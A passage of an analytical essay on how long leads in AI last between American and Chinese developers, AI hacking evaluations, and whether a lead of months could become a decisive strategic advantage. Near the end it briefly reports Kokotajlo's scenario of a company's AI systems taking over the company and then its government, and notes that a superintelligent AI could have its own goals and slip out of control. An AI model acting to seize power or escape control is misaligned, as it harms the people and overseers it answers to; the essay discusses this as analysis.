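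Khrushchev said he wanted to protect Cuba from invasion. The United States had sponsored a failed landing there in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro's government, so this motive was probably real. But Soviet troops and short-range weapons could have deterred an invasion with less risk. Missiles that could reach Washington make more sense if he also wanted to change the nuclear balance, perhaps to gain leverage over Berlin.

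If so, the Soviet lead of 1957 contributed indirectly to the crisis by encouraging the American build-up that Khrushchev was trying to offset. This is uncertain because American planners might have built nearly as many missiles without Sputnik, and Khrushchev might have defended Cuba in the same way if the two sides had been equal. A CIA (1964) staff study called the whole idea of the Cuban bases "radically defective", and its analysts struggled to understand why he had thought it would work.

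During the crisis, crews at Plesetsk put an R-7 with a nuclear warhead on its pad. It was the only time they armed one, and the missile would still have needed eight to twelve hours to launch.

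## How long AI leads last and what ends them

Leads in AI are shorter than most of the great powers' military leads. Since 2024 the most capable model has usually held the lead for only a few weeks, and in late 2026 Chinese developers were about half a year behind American ones. The leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through servers the companies control. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run the models.

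### How long the best model stays best

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that no later model has led for nearly as long. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

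A company can lead for longer than seven weeks, because the model that overtakes its best one is sometimes its own. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, for example, o1 replaced o1-mini and o3-pro replaced o3, and all four came from OpenAI. Developers also now release smaller improvements more often, which shortens each model's time at the top even if rivals aren't catching up any faster.

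### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months for open-weight models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it identified the best open-weight model available and counted the time since the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than that model.

This is a generous test. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. Under this stricter test, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was at least five months behind when it came out on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5).

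A third way to estimate the lead is to convert the gap in points into time. The best open-weight model was on average 8 points below the best closed one. Epoch AI finds that the top score rises by 14 points a year, so the gap equals about seven months of progress.

Other researchers use different tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes scores from another index and counts the time since any closed model first reached the open model's level. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on longer simulated attacks as one released nearly seven months earlier. Lyptus Research rated models by how long the hacking tasks they can complete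 would take a person, as described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure for hacking, and Epoch AI has also compared the two countries directly.

| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, general ability | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
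| AISI, mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| The Decoder on Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Most of these figures are probably too low. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models* finds that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Epoch also cannot score models that American companies have built but not released, so the true lead may be longer. But Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and outsiders know little about those on either side.

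Estimates of the lag also change with the news. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in November that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months as the United States restricted chips and American companies acted against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, puts the lag at two to three months without explaining how the lag was measured. Six to seven months seems the best single estimate for late 2026.

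Some widely reported figures measure the gap in scores instead of time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the gap shrank from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent, "the lowest on record". But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) had already cited a fall from nine to two per cent over thirteen months. These percentages must come from different tests, since 3 per cent could not otherwise be a record low after 2 per cent. A percentage also does not show how many months a rival needs to catch up, and the remaining points may be the hardest to gain.

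Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year, while commentators kept describing China as catching up. Both can be true if the follower improves as fast as the leader, because it reaches the leader's old level every few months but stays the same distance behind.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find software vulnerabilities on its own. An attacker must also write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the vulnerability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured exploit writing, and judged the model a major advance.

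AISI tests models on a simulated attack called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps across a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Nobody defends the network and setting off alarms carries no penalty, so success would not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Across its hacking tests, AISI counts the gains that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April among the largest it has seen.

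OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. If GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's model, Anthropic's public lead over OpenAI lasted at most about three weeks. The actual lead may have been longer or shorter, because each company had its model before the public heard of it.

Anthropic used the interval to help defenders through Project Glasswing, which gave partner organisations access to Mythos Preview before the public release so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that AI was finding many of these flaws, but GPT-5.5 was also available by June, so Glasswing may not account for the whole increase.

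Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, much as dropping foil over Hamburg showed the Germans how Window worked. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per exploit. Defenders therefore benefit from an early start only if their fixes reach users quickly.

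People disagreed about whether restricting such models was still worthwhile. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that governments could no longer keep these abilities from malicious users. That seems premature for June, because the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

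In August Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5 per cent on one hacking test, beating newer Anthropic and OpenAI models. It planned to give access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October Epoch listed GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking but placed it six to seven months behind on its combined score. That score is better evidence than one test chosen by the developer. Anthropic's lead thus lasted weeks against OpenAI and apparently several months against anyone who depends on open weights.

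### How rivals catch up

Rivals often catch up through their own work. GPT-5.5 appeared so soon after Mythos Preview that OpenAI must have been developing it well before Anthropic's announcement. Chinese developers also do a good deal of original research, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* expresses surprise that American companies with far more resources "can't seem to pull away in capabilities".

Part of the explanation is that each step up in ability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a large advantage in chips produces a modest advantage in models. But this does not seem to fully explain why the lag is so short. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, says that the computing power needed to reach a given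 level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the computing power would need about two and a half years to reproduce its rival's model, which is about four times the measured lag.

The comparison is rough because the 16-fold figure covers whole countries, and companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. Still, it suggests that followers gain a lot from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies.

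Published ideas are one source of this help. Dotterrer points out that researchers openly published the basic design of today's language models and the main methods for training them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek combined such techniques in R1, a model that rivalled the best American systems. Other Chinese developers built on its work within months. Dotterrer's claim that leading laboratories release detailed technical reports is less convincing for recent closed models. Epoch AI's database has estimates of the computing power used to train many Chinese open-weight models, but not GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5.

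Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, which probably matters most between American companies. Such moves explain less of China's progress. Dotterrer cites an analysis of R1's roughly two hundred authors, which found that nearly all had studied at Chinese universities and almost half had studied only in China. The share of leading AI researchers working at American institutions fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, but fewer were moving between countries overall.

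Distillation is harder to assess. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, without needing the rival's weights or access to its computers. Ahmed reports that Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation in October, and notes denials from Chinese laboratories. Congress has been considering a bill on distillation, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. ChinaTalk's estimate of about seven months covers every benefit of following, so distillation alone must be worth less.

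ChinaTalk also argues that if American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of material to learn from. Withholding models would hinder only methods that need access to them. Knowing that something is possible would still help Chinese developers, as it helped Soviet physicists after Hiroshima.

Theft of the weights themselves is mostly a fear so far, and there appears to be no public evidence that a government has taken the weights of a leading closed model. The best-known leak was of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023. Volunteers produced improved versions within weeks, but LLaMA was not the leading model and no rival state needed to steal it. American politicians sometimes call distillation "theft" too, which makes the proven cases look more serious than they are.

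Smuggled or restricted hardware can also help a rival. Unlike stolen weights, it provides computing power that the rival can use for its own models. According to The Cipher Brief, a US House committee concluded that DeepSeek was built at least partly on restricted American chips.

### Stolen weights and stolen bomb designs

After Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of a bomb, the Soviets still needed four years to mine uranium and make plutonium. A thief who copied an AI model's weights would have a finished product that could run immediately on suitable chips. The owner could not recall the copy, and the thief could remove its safeguards, as users of open-weight models already can.

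Running a few copies of a model would be cheap. AISI paid roughly $85 for one long attempt at a simulated attack with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, so a thousand attempts would cost about $85,000 at that price. Running millions of copies to do a country's research or office work would take far more computing power, so the American advantage in chips would still matter even if both sides had the same model.

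The thief would also have only that model, without the training data, code or staff needed to make the next one. If China's own developers are seven months behind and improving at the leader's pace, a single theft would save them about seven months, less than the one to two years that the bomb design probably saved. It could save more if the stolen model sped up the thief's own research, or if the thief could steal each new model as it appeared.

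### How fast armed forces adopt AI

The Cipher Brief calls the American lead in AI "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb the technology while rivals need only months to copy it. Aaron Estes, a former defence official, told the publication that military programmes usually get stuck between a prototype and a system that people trust in operations. The programmes need clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who is responsible, and connections to older equipment. Many systems also depend on an internet connection that an enemy would try to cut.

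The United States has tried to speed this up. Dotterrer describes a Defense Department directive to integrate commercial models within thirty days of their public release. But according to the opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, approving a vendor and its model can take more than a year. The government can also lose access to leading models because private companies own them. Anthropic refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

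Slow adoption does not by itself cancel a lead, because the rival has to adopt the technology too:

lead in the field = lag between models + rival's adoption time − own adoption time

If the leader's model is seven months ahead of its rival's and both armed forces take a year to adopt their models, the leader still has its system in service seven months earlier. If the leader takes 14 months and the rival takes six, the rival's system is in service a month earlier. The argument that adoption is slower than imitation therefore matters only if China's armed forces adopt AI faster than America's.

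That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Dotterrer argues that China has built its institutions to move civilian technology quickly into military use. The Cipher Brief reports that the Chinese army has used DeepSeek in its medical services, but a chatbot is much easier to introduce in a hospital than in a command post. Neither piece measures how long either side takes to field a comparable system.

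Hacking is probably the main exception to slow adoption, since attackers can run a model on ordinary servers without connecting it to ships or aircraft. In August Axios reported that researchers had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Such attackers may adopt a new model within days, so nearly all of the lag between models would become a lag in use.

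## Whether a lead of months in AI could be decisive

The American atomic monopoly lasted about eight times as long as the present American lead over China in AI, and the United States won few concessions from the Soviet Union during it. Some writers nevertheless think a lead of months in AI could decide the long-term balance of power, because they expect AI to speed up research so much that a few months would bring as much progress as decades once did. Daniel Kokotajlo gave an early version of this argument and later found a mistake in it.

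### Thirty years of progress in a few months

Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published his argument on an online forum in August 2019. He started from a prediction by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI would change the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that since the Industrial Revolution, a state 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could have conquered the world. One of his examples was naval: the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If progress speeds up, he reasoned, the lead that a conqueror needs shrinks in proportion:

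30 years ÷ 10 = 3 years

30 years ÷ 100 = 0.3 years, or just under four months

Leads of this length are fairly common among technology companies. Kokotajlo also thought an AI company might keep such a lead for several years. During the Industrial Revolution, spies had decades to steal from whole economies, whereas an AI company could keep its discoveries to itself and would need to do so for only a few years. He put the chance that some project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more, even if progress was gradual and many projects took part.

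The claim about 30 years is hard to test, because no state has ever been 30 years ahead of all the others. The claim is more plausible for winning battles than for ruling the world afterwards.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar claim in his essays *Situational Awareness* (2024). Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote him as writing that "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive". He made this conditional on a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one more quickly. AI could then go from about as capable as people to far more capable within a few months.

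Amadori and colleagues call the wider view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader would then use AI to design new weapons and expand its industry, until it could easily disarm its rivals and stop their AI programmes. The paper also quotes a pitch to investors in which Anthropic expected the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 to be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". So far the leading models have changed too often to support this prediction.

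### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

By January 2021 Kokotajlo had withdrawn his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. The two are related like this:

lead in years = lead in ideas ÷ ideas the rival gains per year

If a company is 90 ideas ahead of a rival that gains ten ideas a year, it is nine years ahead. If everyone's research speeds up tenfold, the rival gains a hundred ideas a year, and the same 90-idea lead shrinks to about 11 months. Kokotajlo had assumed that a three-year lead would stay three years long after progress sped up. To keep a three-year lead after a tenfold speedup, the leader would need ten times as many ideas that nobody else had.

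A lead in time can stay constant if every project keeps all its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. Suppose one project has 100 ideas, another has 10, and each doubles its ideas every year. The second project is 3.3 years behind. Ten years later they have 102,400 and 10,240 ideas. The gap has grown from 90 ideas to 92,160, but the second project is still 3.3 years behind.

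In practice, many discoveries become public. Kokotajlo imagined a leader that finds 10 per cent of its new ideas in-house and takes the rest from public research, which helps its rivals equally. The table below extends his example. The leader starts 90 ideas ahead, which is nine years of progress at the initial pace of ten ideas a year. It gains another 200 ideas while the pace rises to a hundred a year. The rival learns every public idea but finds none of its own, an assumption that favours the leader.

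| Share of new ideas the leader finds in-house | Lead in ideas | Ideas the rival gains per year | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 90 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 150 | 70 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 190 | 50 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 270 | 10 | 27 |

With these numbers, the lead grows in time only if the leader finds at least about three-quarters of its new ideas itself. But a lead that shrinks in time can still become more dangerous, because each year now brings ten times as much progress. At the old pace of ten ideas a year, Kokotajlo's 30-year requirement is a lead of 300 ideas. A leader that finds 90 per cent of its new ideas itself would reach that lead about four months after the point shown in the table. At 30 per cent it would need another five years, and at 10 per cent another 19.

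Kokotajlo guessed that doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year acceleration would probably be enough to give a company a decisive strategic advantage, though he called his model "a bit janky". He could be right if the pace keeps rising, but five years would give rivals a long time to respond.

If AI research sped up tenfold and Chinese developers stayed six months behind American ones, the gap would contain five years of progress at the present pace. If they instead stayed the same number of ideas behind, the gap would shrink to less than three weeks. The outcome would probably fall somewhere in between. Following American developers would help Chinese developers keep up, but they learn partly from released models, and training a new model takes time however fast the ideas arrive.

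A reader of Kokotajlo's correction pointed out that spying and leaking are human activities and may not speed up as much as research does. If research ran ten times faster, a document that took a spy three months to deliver would be as out of date as one that took two and a half years to arrive today. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

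### Copies, self-improvement and compounding income

Germany had to build two engines and train a pilot for every Me 262. A company that has trained a better AI model can run it the same day on all its suitable chips, so an improvement in software can spread through an organisation much faster than an aircraft or a bomb. This advantage is greatest in hacking and research, where the work is done on computers. A state would still have to turn better software into drones, missiles or factories to defeat an army, and armed forces have so far been slow to adopt AI.

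Self-improvement is the main reason to think AI leads might grow rather than shrink. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Ten thousand copies would do the work of a million human researchers. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold overall, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. They think the first state to do this could stay ahead for years or even indefinitely.

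A million researchers might make progress only ten times faster, because research also needs experiments, which require chips and electricity. Supporters of the dominance doctrine reply that AI could design faster chips and speed up their production. Those improvements would probably help eventually, but a chip factory takes years to build, so hardware shortages would give a rival some time.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its enemies by means such as a cyberattack on their whole infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralize those weapons too, perhaps by finding every missile submarine or shooting down every missile. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

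*AI and International Security* (2026), an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, gives an example of how faster research could threaten submarines. If AI made undersea sensing improve ten times faster from 2030, it would advance by 2040 as much as it would in a century at the present rate, before the United States had deployed the last of the twelve missile submarines it is now planning. Pruet and colleagues do not predict this. They contrast the hope of Microsoft's chief executive to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25 with a warning that AI could slow science down. If AI let researchers make good predictions from wrong theories, they might keep those theories for longer.

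They also explain how gradual improvement in AI could lead to a sudden military advantage. Suppose a move looks good for seven steps but turns out to be a mistake at the eighth. A commander whose AI plans ten steps ahead can set this trap for an opponent whose AI sees only six. Improving from six steps to seven doesn't help the opponent against this trap, but one more step lets it avoid the trap. Real wars are much less predictable than this, so the effect is likely to be strongest in problems with clear rules, such as logistics.

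A lead in AI could also become decisive through economic feedback, even if AI does not improve itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a 2026 report, models a leading and a following bloc that compete in AI, in its use across the economy and in computing hardware. A lead can compound if better AI speeds up AI research, if wide use generates data that improves the models, or if AI income pays for more chips, which bring in more income. In 40 to 60 per cent of 4,000 simulations, the leader ended with a hundred times the follower's income and the gap was still widening.

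That percentage depends on the range of assumptions fed into the model, so it is not a forecast. Self-improving AI played a part in 96 per cent of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached it through accumulation alone, almost all of them by reinvesting in chips. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about ten years with an intelligence explosion and about 14 and a half years without one, though some runs with an explosion took three. Even in these simulations, a lead of months usually takes years to become dominance.

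The follower can use those years to respond. In the model, a weak response at a twofold income gap was more effective than a strong one later. If the follower waited until the gap was fivefold, slowing the leader's research and restricting its expansion prevented dominance in over 90 per cent of the cases driven by accumulation, but in only 12 per cent of those driven by an intelligence explosion. The model covers only income and leaves out allies, other countries and war. A state that expected its rival to become a hundred times richer would probably do more than restrict trade.

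### What a weaker rival could still do

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost any mental task, would bring easy victories. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Weisiger considers what AGI's better and faster decisions could achieve in war.

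Better decisions help less than one might expect, because an enemy can be unpredictable. In 1940 Germany beat France with a bold advance through the Ardennes. If the French and British commanders had understood the plan sooner, they could have surrounded the attacking force. Even the best plan an AGI might have found would have been a gamble. Well-prepared defenders who spread out, hide and give up ground slowly are also hard to beat by planning alone.

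Weisiger thinks hacking is where AGI is most likely to outperform people, but expects existing precautions to limit the damage. He says an AI has no reliable way to reach a computer that isn't connected to other networks. This may be too confident, since Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium plant, is thought to have reached isolated machines through USB drives. But doing that once took a state with time and good intelligence, and disabling a whole country would be much harder.

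Fast decisions could matter more, for example in coordinating swarms of drones. Weisiger points to Ukraine, where both sides responded to drones with jamming and netting. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so the attacker has to keep replacing its losses, and the speed of its factories limits how far it can advance. Aschenbrenner argues that AI would transform the factories too, with robots making thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. If that happened, it would remove the limit, but the rival would see the factories being built.

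Weisiger's strongest argument concerns nuclear weapons. He thinks no rational government would try to disarm a nuclear power as long as hiding the weapons is easier than finding them and even one successful retaliatory strike would be intolerable. Supporters of the dominance doctrine think AI could make finding them easier than hiding them, but a disarming strike would have to be almost perfect. If an attacker had to destroy 100 launchers and had an independent 99 per cent chance with each, the chance of destroying them all would be about 37 per cent (0.99^100). At 99.9 per cent it would be about 90 per cent, which still leaves about one chance in ten of nuclear retaliation unless missile defences intercepted the surviving missiles.

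The hiding side could use AI too. An article from the Modern War Institute suggests that underwater drones could imitate the signature of a missile submarine, and that AI could feed false images to the enemy's satellites. It predicts that finders and hiders will keep overtaking each other, and that any decisive lead will be short and hard to recognise at the time. This seems more likely than a permanent advantage for either side, but a government that believed its rival's submarines were briefly visible could be tempted to attack.

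Military victory would not guarantee political control either. The United States was far ahead of its enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose its preferred form of government on either country. Weisiger expects AI propaganda to do little to change this, because people who suspect that a message comes from an enemy's AI may resist harder.

These arguments are mostly about war between states, but some people worry that a company could take power without one. Christiano accepted that a major power, though not a company, might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that a company could instead take over its own government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery", perhaps after its own AI systems had taken over the company. Nuclear weapons would not protect a government against this. But the company would have to hide its lead from officials who could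 inspect, tax or shut it down, and governments are already watching these companies closely.

### How large the gap would have to be

The size of the lead matters as well as what AI can do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that an AI able to overwhelm today's armed forces might not overwhelm a rival whose own AI was only slightly worse. If AI develops through a series of capability levels, the winner might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15, for example.

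How many levels a lag of months amounts to depends on the speed of progress. If a new level arrived every month, a rival seven months behind would be seven levels behind. For the rival to be 15 levels behind, a new level would have to arrive about every two weeks and the lag would have to stay at seven months. Kokotajlo's correction gives a reason to doubt that the lag would stay the same, unless the leader was making most of the progress itself.

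Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give other reasons to expect small gaps. Diminishing returns to computing power and data make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it, and theft and distillation also help rivals. They acknowledge that AI might find ever more efficient training methods, which could let a leader escape diminishing returns for a while. Both sides of the debate are largely guessing how quickly those discoveries would run out.

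In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set two conditions for a decisive military advantage from superintelligence, AI far beyond people at nearly everything. It would have to raise military capability extremely fast and defeat the rival's nuclear deterrent. A gradual rise would fail because other states could build their own systems or interfere while the leader was still vulnerable. Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the case for racing to ask what else would follow from them, but they do not argue that either condition will hold.

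The leader faces a dilemma over secrecy. If rivals can steal its work, they will keep up. If they cannot, and they expect to end up at the leader's mercy, they have a strong reason to attack its data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader might avoid an attack, and they see a problem with each. Rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then they would not be racing. The leader might try to hide its progress, but so large a project would be almost impossible to hide. Rivals might think they can still win, but a race that close would leave no time for safety.

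Pruet and colleagues reach a similar result with two imaginary nations, one permanently behind the other. The weaker nation loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI brings gradual gains, but an attack becomes more attractive if the gains are abrupt and decisive. So the stronger the case that a short lead would be decisive, the more likely a rival is to try to end it by force.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on the expectation that states will deter one another from seeking an AI monopoly by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, missiles. They oppose a secret American project to build superintelligence first, because satellites could easily find it and China would not wait for it to succeed. They think superintelligence could be overwhelming, but they expect rivals to stop anyone from getting it alone.

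Aschenbrenner hopes the United States can avoid such a confrontation by getting so far ahead that China agrees to limits on dangerous AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. This plan is weakest just before the lead becomes obvious, when China would have the most reason to act and little reason to trust the American offer. Aschenbrenner acknowledges the risk of last-ditch military attempts to sabotage the American effort.

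All these strategies work only if a rival can tell when the leader is getting close, which may not be possible. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not how capable its models are. A rival might strike against an advantage that did not exist, or notice a real one too late. The missile gap was a mistake about missile sites, which are much easier to assess than software capabilities.

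### Where nuclear comparisons mislead

Much of this debate borrows from the history of the atomic bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. The critics it cites point out that AI has uses across the whole economy, while the bomb is a single kind of weapon. Private companies lead AI development, software is hard to detect, and experts still disagree about what the dangers are.

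The bombing of Hiroshima showed the world in a single day that the United States had a working new weapon. The Modern War Institute expects AI to change the balance of power more slowly, because electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through economies. A country that is second to invent a technology but first to use it widely could come out ahead. A lead in AI may also be harder to detect. In 1949 American aircraft collected radioactive dust that revealed the Soviet nuclear test, and some officials still refused to believe it. There will be no equivalent signal when a company builds a superintelligence, and its own staff may disagree about whether it has.

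Unlike a bomb, a superintelligent AI could have goals of its own, and a state that lost control of one would no longer hold the lead. Katzke and Futerman argue that the sudden jump in ability needed for a decisive military advantage would also make the AI hardest to control, because nobody would have time to test new safeguards.

Writing on AI can misuse this history. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, state as fact the disputed claim that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Many proposals for controlling AI rely on a comparison between uranium and AI chips, which also needs care. Soviet prospectors got around General Groves's control of uranium by finding more, but a state that cannot buy or smuggle advanced chips has to learn to make them. Control over chips might therefore slow a rival for longer than control over uranium did.

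Hatz still thinks the analogy is useful, partly because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. One work she reviews treats the failure of the Baruch Plan as a warning that rivals would think an AI agreement unfair if it locked in one country's lead. The same work argues that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after both superpowers could destroy each other. If that is right, the rivals of a country that tries to turn a short lead in AI into a permanent settlement will probably refuse to sign until they have caught up.
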